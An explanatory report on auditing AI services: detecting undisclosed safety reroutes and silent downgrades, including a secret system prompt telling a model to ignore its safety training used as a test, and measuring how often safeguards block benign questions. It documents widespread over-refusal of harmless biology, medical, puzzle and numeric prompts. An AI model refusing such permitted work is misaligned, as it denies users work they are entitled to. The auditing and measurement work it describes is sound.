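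The best evidence came from data that ChatGPT sent to the user's browser with each reply. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges and found that in some of them this data listed the answering model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. Beebom's *ChatGPT Gets Parental Controls as GPT-4o Users Push Back* reported that Tibor Blaho, who studies unreleased features in AI products, found switches to the same model when conversations turned to depression, sadness or loneliness.

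The name came from OpenAI's own system, so it is strong evidence that the switches happened, but the evidence about what caused them is weaker. Lex compares two requests to condense a reply, one plain and one with praise and a pet name for the model. Only the second went to the safety model. Lex treats this as proof that the router reacts to emotional language, but it is one pair from one user's chat log, and earlier messages or chance could also explain the difference.

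Asking ChatGPT which model was active was a poor substitute for a notice, because users first had to suspect a switch. OpenAI also routed each message separately, so a neutral question about the model might have gone to the default model even if the safety model had written the previous reply. Many of the complaints came from people who had chosen GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026, so nobody can repeat their observations.

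### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

Anthropic went further in June 2026, when it disclosed Fable 5's silent downgrades in the model's system card but hid them from users as they happened. The safeguard targeted frontier model development, such as requests about building large-scale training systems and designing AI chips, according to the original system card (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, rather than hand them to another model.

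The card named three possible methods. Anthropic could change the prompt before it reached the model, add a "steering vector" (a set of numbers that shifts the model's activations and so its behaviour), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts the model by training a small number of weights. With any of these, the field naming the model would presumably have stayed the same.

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That is very little traffic overall, but it could be a large share of what those organisations send. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would affect 30% of their traffic. If they sent ten times the average, it would affect 3%.

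Anthropic added the safeguard because Fable 5 might help other developers build equally risky systems without comparable protections. It hid the safeguard to release the model sooner. In a post that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one, it said, could be targeted more narrowly, allowing a quick release with "very few false positives". Outsiders could not check that claim, because a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard had wrongly triggered or the model had made a mistake.

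Objections began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, asked in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* why Anthropic had not used a classifier that downgrades requests openly, as it did for biology. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that by the day after the launch, Anthropic had decided to use such a classifier. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why. It also warned that they might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

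Under the new design, flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API gives a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to reflect this. The change may have made the safeguard less precise, but users can now see and count its mistakes.

### Statistical tests for an undeclared switch

If the vendor doesn't signal a reroute, the simplest test is to ask the model what it is. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried this on several models whose weights anyone can download. The models could usually name their family and developer, but fewer than 5% of attempts to get technical details such as their size succeeded. A hidden instruction to claim another identity made the answers much less reliable.

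Statistical tests compare the replies themselves. Researchers designed them to catch companies that advertise one model and secretly serve a cheaper one for some requests. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts and collect replies from a trusted copy of the advertised model. These are the reference outputs.
2. Send the same prompts to the service.
3. Calculate a number that measures how much the service's replies differ from the reference.
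4. Work out how large this number gets by chance when the service is honest, and set a threshold that an honest service would exceed in only, say, 5% of audits. This is the false-alarm rate.
5. Simulate a service that swaps a known share of its replies, and see how often the test catches it. This is the test's power. A power of 0.69 means that the test would catch the swap in 69 out of 100 audits.

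Cai and colleagues evaluated a test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar the replies are within each set and between the two sets. Let *x* and *x′* be replies from the service, *y* and *y′* replies from the reference model, and *k* the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. Then

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x′*) + average *k*(*y*, *y′*) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

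If both sets come from the same model, replies are as similar between the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set the threshold, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the replies between the two sets and recalculates the result to see how much it varies by chance.

The test was weak against partial substitution. Cai and colleagues used it to look for compressed versions of two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. When the compressed model wrote 20% of the replies, the test's power fell to about 0.05, the same as its false-alarm rate, so it did no better than raising alarms at random.

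*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference model both to write replies and to score them. For each prompt, the researchers take one reply from the service and 100 from the reference model. They score each reply by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens each of its tokens comes. If the service's reply scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference replies, its rank is 0.73, with ties broken at random. Over many prompts, an honest service's ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers measure departures from an even spread with the standard Cramér–von Mises test and set the threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate.

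The scores here are each test's power averaged over all substitution rates from 0 to 100%, with 100 replies from the service per audit. Against a heavily compressed version of Gemma, an open Google model, the rank test scored 0.39 and MMD 0.21. Against a lightly compressed version, both scored about 0.05, too low to be useful. The rank test did much better, at 0.86 to 0.90, when the service secretly added a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that told the model to ignore its safety training.

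Honest services can also differ from the auditor's copy, for example because they use another temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published in October 2026, try to allow for this. They calculate how surprising each reply is under the advertised model, compared with what that model would normally write:

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / √(total variance of surprise)

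The surprise of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the totals include every token in the reply. Mei and colleagues first find the temperature at which the *z* scores of the whole batch balance out around zero, which removes differences that affect every reply. They then count the replies that are still very surprising at that temperature, with a *z* above 3.

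To set the threshold, they simulate honest audits under 16 to 19 different configurations, find the count that each exceeds only 5% of the time, and take the highest of these counts. For a batch of 200 replies, the threshold was between 5 and 8, depending on the model and type of request. On 26 ordinary services running the advertised models, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, within their 10% limit.

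Mei and colleagues tried 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. When the substitute wrote 10% of 200 replies, API-TAIL had a power of at least 0.69 in 13 of them. In the other three, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, and power was 0.42, 0.33 and zero. For long replies from that release on its developer's own platform, power never exceeded 0.07, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the replies swapped. These failures matter for detecting safety reroutes because vendors often send flagged requests to one of their own earlier models.

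Each audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing. But the auditor must have the advertised model's weights to score the replies and set the threshold. The rank test needs the weights too, along with 100 fresh reference replies per prompt. MMD can work with text alone, as long as the reference replies come from a source the auditor trusts.

### Why these tests transfer poorly to safety reroutes

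A company that swaps models to save money can do so on any request, but a safety classifier reroutes only certain topics. Zhu and colleagues' formula for a dishonest service allows for this:

*P*(reply) = (1 − *q*(*x*)) × *P*(reply from advertised model) + *q*(*x*) × *P*(reply from substitute)

Here *q*(*x*) is the probability that the service swaps models on prompt *x*. In their experiments, *q* was the same for every prompt. With a safety classifier, *q* is close to zero for most prompts and may be close to one for a few.

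Random prompts will usually miss the reroutes. Suppose the system reroutes 0.05% of ordinary requests, the share that Anthropic's two-stage classifier refused on Sonnet 4.5. An audit of 200 random requests would have only a 9.5% chance of including at least one reroute, so even a test that recognised every reroute would find none in about nine audits out of ten. An audit would need about 6,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including one.

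Sending more requests doesn't solve the problem for a test that looks for odd replies. At a rate of 0.05%, an auditor would need 40,000 requests to get about 20 rerouted replies, the number API-TAIL had at 10% substitution. If 1% of the replies that weren't rerouted also look odd, there would be about 400 of those, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by 20, so the auditor couldn't distinguish the rerouted replies from chance variation.

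Auditors can do much better by choosing prompts on the topics that trigger the classifier. If the classifier reroutes half of all virology questions, 200 such questions will produce about 100 reroutes. But this works only when auditors know which topics to try. Anthropic names its categories, whereas ChatGPT users had to work out what set off the router.

Even with targeted prompts, the auditor lacks reference replies to compare against. Vendors of closed models such as Claude and GPT keep the weights, so outsiders cannot run the rank test or API-TAIL. They could collect reference replies from the vendor's API, but replies on the topics of interest pass through the same classifiers. Anthropic's vetted partners are better placed because they can use Mythos 5, the same model without the relevant safeguards. If their access covers biology, they could in principle compare its replies with the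 safeguarded model's on the same biology questions.

Anyone with API access can instead call Opus 4.8, the suspected substitute, directly and train a text classifier to tell its writing from Fable 5's on harmless topics. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such classifiers were about 98% accurate across different models but only about 80% accurate between larger and smaller models of one series. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 80% of each model's replies, and 20 out of 1,000 replies are reroutes. It would correctly flag 16 of them and wrongly flag 196 replies from Fable 5. It might also perform worse on biology than on the topics it was trained on.

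Chat apps also complicate the test because they have their own system prompts. API-TAIL tested one service that openly adds a system prompt and flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones. An auditor who ran the test on a chat app could easily mistake the vendor's standard instructions for a different model.

A weakened reply from the same model, as with Fable 5's original safeguard, is even harder to detect. Zhu and colleagues detected a hidden system prompt with high statistical power, so a changed prompt can be clearly detectable. But their prompt was meant to change the model's behaviour drastically, it applied to every topic, and they had an unmodified copy for comparison. Anthropic designed its safeguard to affect only one kind of work. Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, accompanied by apparent distress. Users might have noticed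 those failures, but Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

Without a copy of the model, an auditor would have to look for a drop in the quality of the answers. Suppose the safeguard cuts the share of tasks that Fable 5 solves from 70% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at a 5% false-alarm rate, the auditor would need about 350 tasks with the safeguard and 350 without it. If the drop were from 70% to 30%, about 20 of each would be enough. The auditor would also need the unweakened model's results to come from the same kind of task, because tasks from another field could be easier or harder and change the scores on their own.

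Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments as an alternative. These are protected areas of a processor that can prove to an outsider which code and weights they are running. In their test on an 8-billion-parameter model, using one reduced tokens processed per second by less than 3% on a busy server. If the proof also covered the router and any changes to the prompt or activations, it could reveal both a reroute and a weakened reply. The vendor would have to build this into its service and let outsiders check the proofs.

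## Measuring block rates with test questions

An outsider who can recognise a block can also measure how often harmless questions cause one. The usual method is to send the system a probe set, a fixed collection of test questions that should all get an answer, and count how many don't. Since June 2026, researchers using this method on several Claude models have found block rates from zero to 100%, with much of the variation due to the questions they chose.

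### Designing a probe

A probe study has six steps:

1. Choose benign questions by topic. Some should lie close to the subjects the classifier guards, and others should have nothing to do with them.
2. Fix the wording of everything around the question, including the instructions and the answer format.
3. Send each question in a fresh session, so that earlier questions can't affect the result.
4. Send the same questions to a control model, which lacks the classifier under test.
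5. Decide in advance what counts as a block, and apply that rule mechanically.
6. Record the date, the surface, the account and its settings, and the exact name of the model.

The unrelated questions show whether something other than the topic is triggering the classifier. If the system blocks an algebra question, the cause is probably the account or the text around the question.

In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a rule for coding outcomes. They asked 52 models 542 biology questions, 144 of them benign, ten times each. If the API reported that it had refused or filtered the reply, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three small language models read the reply and voted on whether it contained what the user had asked for. The three agreed in about 96% of cases. A rule like this separates blocks by the system from refusals by the model itself, which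 come from its training and would continue if the vendor removed the classifier.

Account settings can hide blocks. By default, the Claude app and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, switch to a weaker model when a classifier blocks a request. An auditor who checks only for error messages would then record the weaker model's answers as successes for Fable.

### The June 2026 probe and its margins of error

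The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* followed most of these steps in June 2026. It used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions. A script sent each question to Fable 5 through Claude Code in a separate process, with a fixed instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. An error message about Anthropic's usage policy counted as a block. The script sent the same questions to Opus 4.8, the control model, in the same way.

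| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | 95% interval | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0–8% | 0 of 45 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80–100% | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36–80% | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30–75% | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48–89% | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–20% | 0 of 15 |
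| All | 43 of 120 | 28–45% | 0 of 120 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how long muscles take to recover their energy stores after exercise. Because Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, neither the questions nor the script can explain the blocks. Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology at launch, so most of the blocks probably reflect that policy rather than a malfunction.

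The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects. It would have been 57% without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, and 71% with only high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine. With only mathematics, it would have been zero. The rates for single subjects are more informative, but each is based on only 15 questions.

The intervals in the table allow for this. They come from the Wilson formula, which gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with an observed share. If *p̂* is the observed share, *n* is the number of questions and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, then

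interval = [*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For virology, *p̂* is 11/15, or 73%, and the formula gives 69% ± 21 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 89%. The simpler textbook margin, *p̂* ± *z* × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), fails when a probe finds that the classifier blocks none or all of the questions. For 0 blocks in 45 questions, it gives a margin of zero, even though 45 questions can't prove that the classifier never blocks such material.

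When a test finds no blocks, a shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same ceiling as the Wilson formula. If the true block rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no blocks in *n* questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*. For 45 questions that is 6.7%, compared with 7.9% from the Wilson formula and 6.4% from an exact calculation. The probe's author calls the 0 of 45 "clean", but it is compatible with a true rate as high as roughly 6 to 8%. If Fable 5 blocked one mathematics, philosophy or econometrics question in 20, a probe of this size would have about a 10% chance of finding no blocks.

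The author also concludes, on weak evidence, that the classifier is stricter on high-school biology than on virology. Only four of the 30 questions in the two subjects were unblocked, all of them in virology. If those four had been scattered at random, they would all have fallen in the same subject about one time in ten. The first 15 questions in a file are also not a random sample, and neighbouring questions may resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the table suggests.

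### Medical questions and the effect of wording

The July study by Okonkwo and colleagues was far larger, with 6,845 questions from eight biomedical benchmarks. It asked each question once.

| Benchmark | Material | Refused by Fable 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases from lists of symptoms | 1,115 of 1,122 | 99.4% |
| PathVQA | Images of tissue | 71 of 171 | 41.5% |
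| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 200 of 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 222 of 1,273 | 17.4% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 305 of 2,450 | 12.4% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist clinical images | 32 of 400 | 8.0% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Radiology images | 0 of 429 | 0% |

The paper's counts show refusals on six of the eight benchmarks, not five as stated in its discussion. Those six account for all 1,945 refusals in the study, so VQA-RAD and SLAKE had none.

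As in June, the pooled rate is not very informative. It is 28%, but more than half of the refusals came from RareBench, which supplied a sixth of the questions. Without RareBench, the rate would be about 15%.

Okonkwo and colleagues used three control models: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5. On the text benchmarks, none refused more than 0.4% of questions. The controls also helped to rule out difficulty as the cause of Fable 5's misses on MedQA. Fable 5 missed 258 questions, counting refusals, and all three controls answered 215 of those correctly. On SLAKE, however, Opus 4.8 refused 7% of the questions and Fable 5 refused none, so a control can refuse more often than the model being tested.

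On MedQA, the refusals clustered in basic science. Questions from Step 1 of the US licensing exam, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, made up 92.3% of the refused questions but only 45.1% of the answered ones. This works out to Fable 5 refusing about 30% of Step 1 questions and about 3% of the rest. A classifier that reacts to biological mechanisms would produce this pattern, since the later steps deal more with treating patients.

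The RareBench prompt presented the model as a clinical decision support system, listed a patient's symptoms and asked for ten possible diagnoses. To test whether the clinical role was causing the refusals, Okonkwo and colleagues removed it and sent the 1,115 refused cases again. Fable 5 refused 1,011 of them again and answered 104. The researchers concluded that wording explained little and that the type of disease mattered most. They based the second conclusion on refusal rates for the four collections of cases within RareBench, which they say were measured with the original prompt.

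Those rates can't come from the original prompt. Fable 5 refused all but seven cases with that prompt, yet the reported refusal rate of 48.8% for the 82 cases in one collection, HMS, would leave 42 unrefused. The totals for the four collections match the re-run, in which Fable 5 again refused 1,011 of 1,115 cases.

| Collection | Cases sent again | Refused again | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 622 (99.7%) | 2 |
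| LIRICAL | 369 | 315 (85.4%) | 54 |
| HMS | 82 | 40 (48.8%) | 42 |
| MME | 40 | 34 (85.0%) | 6 |
| Total | 1,115 | 1,011 (90.7%) | 104 |

Removing the clinical role from the prompt made almost no difference in RAMEDIS, where the refused cases were mostly severe metabolic disorders in children. In HMS, it let through about half of the previously refused cases, and those were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. The effect of the wording therefore depended on the type of disease, which the 9% average hides. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the original prompt let through only 0.6% of cases and repeating it should have let through only about seven more. But Okonkwo and colleagues did not repeat it, so a change in the classifier between the two runs could also have contributed.

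Wording had an even larger effect in a study unrelated to medicine. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) examined whether Claude's text carries a detectable watermark. In September 2026, Desyatirikov sent Fable 5.1 thousands of requests to complete a short sentence with a number and the name of a fruit. In the simplest form of the task, the system refused 0.3% of 3,510 requests. For a variant with two lines of text, it refused all eight requests in one phrasing and none of 936 in another. When the sentence contained a 40-digit number, it refused 44% of 8,840 requests with one layout of the digits and none of 2,304 with another. Shortening the number to 28 digits made little difference, but at 25 digits the refusals almost disappeared.

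Desyatirikov used two other Claude models as controls. Sonnet 5 refused none of its 2,304 requests and Haiku 4.5 none of its 5,850, so the content of the task was unlikely to be the problem. The refusals also made his own experiment inconclusive, because they ranged from 78 to 177 depending on the last digit of the number, and his plan ruled out drawing a conclusion if refusals clustered in this way.

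A test question with a single wording measures the block rate only for that wording, and a small change can move the rate from zero to nearly half. Writing each question in several ways would show how much the result depends on phrasing.

### Cybersecurity blocks on puzzles

In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (August 2026), Ozelim and Zenil reported a case in which the questions had no apparent topic. They showed models pairs of binary strings, each pair the input and output of a hidden program, and asked for the program's output for a new input. Each of 120 tasks appeared nine times, with zero to eight examples, for 1,080 queries in total. The strings contained no code or instructions, but Fable 5 refused 16% of the queries, and the API gave the category as "cyber".

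The number of blocked tasks also depended on how many examples the prompt contained. It peaked at 35 of the 120 tasks with four examples and fell to 12 with eight, so at least 23 tasks blocked with four examples got through with eight.

Ozelim and Zenil ran the same prompts in three configurations:

| Configuration | Queries without an answer | Accuracy with eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 alone | 16% | 89%, or 99% of those answered |
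| Opus 4.8 alone | 1 of 1,080 | 74% |
| Fable 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 | 43 of 1,080 (4%) | 92% |

The comparison separates two reasons for a low score, wrong answers and blocked answers. Opus 4.8 answered almost everything but was often wrong, whereas Fable 5 was nearly always right when its answer got through. The fallback recovered most of the lost queries, but 43 still had no answer, and the fallback had also refused 38 of these. This is odd because Opus 4.8 refused only one query when Ozelim and Zenil called it directly. If Fable 5 again refused about 170 queries, the fallback refused more than a fifth of them. A model may therefore behave differently as a fallback than when called directly, and testing it only by direct calls would not reveal this.

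Opus 5 refused all 27 queries in a pilot, and refused them again when Ozelim and Zenil replayed them. A system prompt explaining that the queries belonged to a benchmark made no difference. The Wilson formula gives a lower bound of 88% on the true refusal rate for such queries.

Three later benchmarks ran into similar blocks. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, reports that Fable 5 repeatedly refused four harmless creative prompts as "violative cyber content". *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) gave models 600 logic puzzles hidden in fictional letters, receipts and logbooks. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict how a software environment, such as a text game or a business database, would respond to an action. It attributes nearly all of the refusals to Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards.

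| Model | Blocked by content filters in *EnigmaForge* (September, 600 puzzles) | Refused in *GlobeBench* (October, 1,632 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 0 |
| Fable 5 | 206 (34%) | 1,309 (80%) |
| Opus 5 | 176 (29%) | 1,044 (64%) |
| Fable 5.1 | 585 (98%) | 668 (41%) |
| Opus 5.5 | At most 9 (2%) | 675 (41%) |

Fable 5.1 refused about half as many items in *GlobeBench* as Fable 5 did, but nearly three times as many puzzles in *EnigmaForge*. An auditor who had only one of these results would wrongly predict the other. Neither result contradicts Anthropic's statement that users should see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions with Fable 5.1, because that figure was for Claude Code sessions. But the *EnigmaForge* result shows that a vendor's average trigger rate can fall while the rate for one kind of harmless request rises steeply.

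The form of the puzzle mattered too. Eisner presented some puzzles as prose and others as formal statements of the same facts. Opus 5 refused all 120 of the formal versions but accepted some of the prose versions. Binary strings and long numbers also set off Claude's safeguards, so dense symbolic text may be a common cause, though none of these studies tested that directly.

Missing answers also distort benchmark rankings. Fable 5.1 finished last in *EnigmaForge*, with an average score of 0.023 out of 1, because blocked puzzles counted as zero. On the 14 puzzles that were not blocked, it scored between 0.91 and 1. Eisner treats such scores as lower bounds and reports the blocks in a separate table. Saban and colleagues count refusals as failures, and Opus 5.5 still came third out of 20 models.

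### What benchmark organisations saw

Organisations that run benchmarks for a living met the same problem when Fable 5 came out. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* collects their reports:

- Artificial Analysis, which had access before launch, saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, a combination of ten tests. Most of those tasks were science questions.
- Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.
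- Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.
- The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations, because Anthropic would have kept its private questions for 30 days.

These rates differ mainly because the tests contain different amounts of biology, chemistry and security. Artificial Analysis's 8% is a share of tasks, not sessions, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim that fewer than 5% of ordinary sessions had a fallback.

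Vals AI published scores with and without the fallback, which can be used to estimate how often the model refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% (second place) when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% (94th place) when refusals counted as failures. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the questions, because the 37.6-point difference consists of questions that it refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. It can't have refused more than 44.4%, because it answered at least 55.6% itself. This assumes that both scores come from the same run.

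On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. A buyer who looked at the index alone would not learn that the model was close to unusable for graduate science without a fallback.

The figures from Agents' Last Exam are harder to reconcile. Claude Code with Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took over, for a combined pass rate of 22.0%. If every task counted equally, Opus 4.8 would have taken over in about 15% of them, but the reported share is 35%. The 35% may include tasks that the evaluators left out of the combined score, or they may have weighted tasks unequally.

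### Sample sizes for rare blocks

Fifteen questions are enough to show that a classifier blocks most high-school biology questions. Checking a low rate takes far more questions because blocks are rare. Anthropic's two-stage classifier refused 0.05% of queries to Sonnet 4.5, or one in 2,000. By the rule of three, an auditor would need 3/0.0005, or 6,000, questions without a single block to support a ceiling of 0.05%.

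A classifier with a true rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the ceiling, would still fail that test about 45% of the time by blocking at least one of the 6,000 questions. An auditor who planned to allow one block would need about 9,500 questions to support the same ceiling.

Estimating the rate is harder than putting a ceiling on it. To measure a rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

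*n* = 1.96² × (1 − *p*) / (*p* × *r*²)

questions. For a margin of 20% either way, *r* is 0.2.

| True block rate | Questions needed for a margin of 20% either way |
|---|---|
| 36% | About 170 |
| 5% | About 1,800 |
| 0.5% | About 19,000 |
| 0.05% | About 192,000 |

When the block rate is low, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of blocks. A margin of error of 20% of the rate requires about 96 blocks, so at a rate of 0.05% an auditor has to send about 192,000 questions.

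All of these numbers are valid only if the questions are independent. If an auditor sends the same question ten times, the results will mostly agree, so ten attempts provide little more information than one. If each question appears *m* times and the correlation between results for the same question is *ρ*, the effective sample size is the number of attempts divided by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*. Marshall and colleagues asked 144 benign questions ten times each, for 1,440 attempts per model. With a correlation of 0.9, this would be equivalent to about 158 independent questions. Repeats are still useful for checking whether the classifier treats a question consistently, but they can't replace new questions.

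The same problem arises when questions are variations of one another. Eisner's 600 puzzles come from 120 families of five versions each, so he calculates his error margins by family. A vendor's 0.05% is also a rate for the mix of requests that real users send. Even 192,000 exam questions would give a precise rate only for exam questions, and applying it to ordinary traffic would take further work.

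### Other causes of a block

Even if a probe counts blocks correctly, the classifier may not have caused all of them, because the model may have declined some requests itself. Phrases such as "I can't help with that" don't distinguish the two, so an auditor should rely on the API's refusal signal where there is one. This error is probably small in the June probe, which counted only system errors. Anthropic's tests without the classifiers also suggest that the model itself rarely declines benign prompts.

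The control model may have safeguards of its own. The ideal control would be Mythos 5, but only vetted partners can use it. Most studies use Opus 4.8 instead, which works well for exam questions but less well for material closer to the subjects the classifiers cover. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents find security flaws in mobile software, recorded blocks by Anthropic in 24 of 96 runs with Opus 4.8 and 42 of 99 with Opus 5. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which used models to screen biological sequences, Opus 4.8 refused 18 of 100 benign test sequences and Sonnet 5 refused 37.

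Using Opus 4.8 as the control hides some of the blocks an auditor is looking for. Suppose Fable blocks 60 of 100 benign security questions and Opus 4.8 blocks 18 of the same 60. The auditor can attribute 42 blocks to Fable's stricter safeguards but can't explain the other 18, which Fable's classifier may also have caused. It therefore makes sense to report the two models' results question by question and to add a control from another company. In *MobileCybench*, agents running two OpenAI models and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 were never blocked in 276 runs, although they also used a different coding tool.

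In agent tests, a run can be blocked and still succeed. The two Claude agents in *MobileCybench* were blocked 86 times in 66 runs, but some continued after a block, and in 11 of those runs the agent still triggered a vulnerability. Counting every blocked run as a failure would have understated the agents' performance.

The text around the question can also set off the classifier. In a coding tool, this text includes a long system prompt, tool names and descriptions, and sometimes the user's files. A tool with a name like "vulnerability scanner" could plausibly raise the score of every test question. An auditor can check for this by sending a few trivial questions with exactly the same surrounding text.

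The account used for testing may also affect the block rate. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes a complaint from Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that in Claude Code, Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of almost every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" with no project files open. His report doesn't establish whether his account history, a stored setting or something else was responsible. If he had run the June probe from that account, it would probably have shown a 100% block rate in every subject. The probe's 45 unrelated questions make it unlikely that the account it used had this kind of fault.

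OpenAI and Anthropic both consider an account's standing, which running the probe can change. A script that sends hundreds of virology questions in an hour doesn't resemble a student's normal use. If the system becomes stricter during the probe, subjects at the end of the list will appear to have higher block rates than those at the start. Shuffling the questions and repeating the first few at the end would reveal this, as would splitting the probe between several accounts. None of these precautions would help if a vendor recognised an auditor's accounts and deliberately treated them differently.

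Results also vary from run to run. When Ozelim and Zenil resent the same 898 prompts to Fable 5 a few hours later, they got the same answer in only 86% of cases. This figure measures agreement in the content of the answers, not in whether prompts were blocked. But most of the studies described here asked each question once, so they can't distinguish a consistent block from an occasional one. Fable 5 answered two of the three RareBench cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited condition, and refused the other.

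### Retuning between measurements

A vendor can change a classifier at any time without renaming the model. For example, on 1 July 2026 Anthropic introduced a cybersecurity classifier that it expected to flag harmless coding requests more often, but it did not publish how much more often.

The independent measurements can't fill this gap. The June probe found no blocks in 15 computer security questions, whereas Ozelim and Zenil later found that 16% of their queries triggered the cybersecurity classifier. The retuning may explain the difference, but so may the material, since the June probe used textbook security questions and Ozelim and Zenil used lists of binary strings. It is also possible that the rate didn't change, because 0 blocks in 15 questions is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to 20%. Isolating the effect of the new classifier would have required sending the same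 questions before and after 1 July, and no one appears to have published such a comparison.

Marshall and colleagues measured change over time, though not on Fable. On 2 July, they repeated their May tests on four models: GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On questions that models should refuse, Gemini's refusal rate had risen by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's had fallen by 15 and Grok's by 12. On benign questions, all four stayed within about two points of their earlier results, so a probe of only benign questions would have missed these changes. In May, none of Gemini's refusals had occurred at the API level, but in July almost all of them did, which suggests that Google had added or switched on an external filter.

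No one appears to have repeated the June probe or the July biomedical study since Anthropic retrained Fable 5's biology classifier in August. Later measurements don't show whether the retraining changed how often biology questions are blocked, because they used puzzles, numbers and software environments. Where they identify the cause of a block, it is the cybersecurity classifier.

A rough check would require rerunning only the 15 high-school biology questions that Fable 5 blocked in June. If the 85% fall in biology fallbacks that Anthropic reported applied to high-school biology, Fable 5 should now block about two of them. Two out of 15 has a Wilson interval of 4% to 38%, well below the 80% to 100% found in June, so 15 questions would be enough to confirm a large fall on textbook biology, but not to tell a fall of 85% from one of 70%. RareBench would be a stricter test because diagnosing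 a metabolic disorder is harder to distinguish from professional biology, and its 1,122 cases would give a much narrower margin of error.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an independent block rate for Fable 5.2 either, on any set of questions.

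## From test questions to ordinary traffic

In June 2026, Fable 5 blocked 36% of the questions in an independent probe, while Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions had a fallback. Both figures can be right because they cover different mixes of topics. Five of the eight subjects chosen for the probe were close to topics that the classifiers guard, while most of Anthropic's users asked about something else. An auditor can make the two figures more comparable by weighting the block rate in each topic by that topic's share of real traffic.

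### Reweighting by topic

Let *w*ₖ be the share of traffic that falls in topic *k*, and *r*ₖ the block rate that a probe found for that topic. The estimated block rate for all traffic, *R*, is the sum over topics:

*R* = Σ *w*ₖ × *r*ₖ

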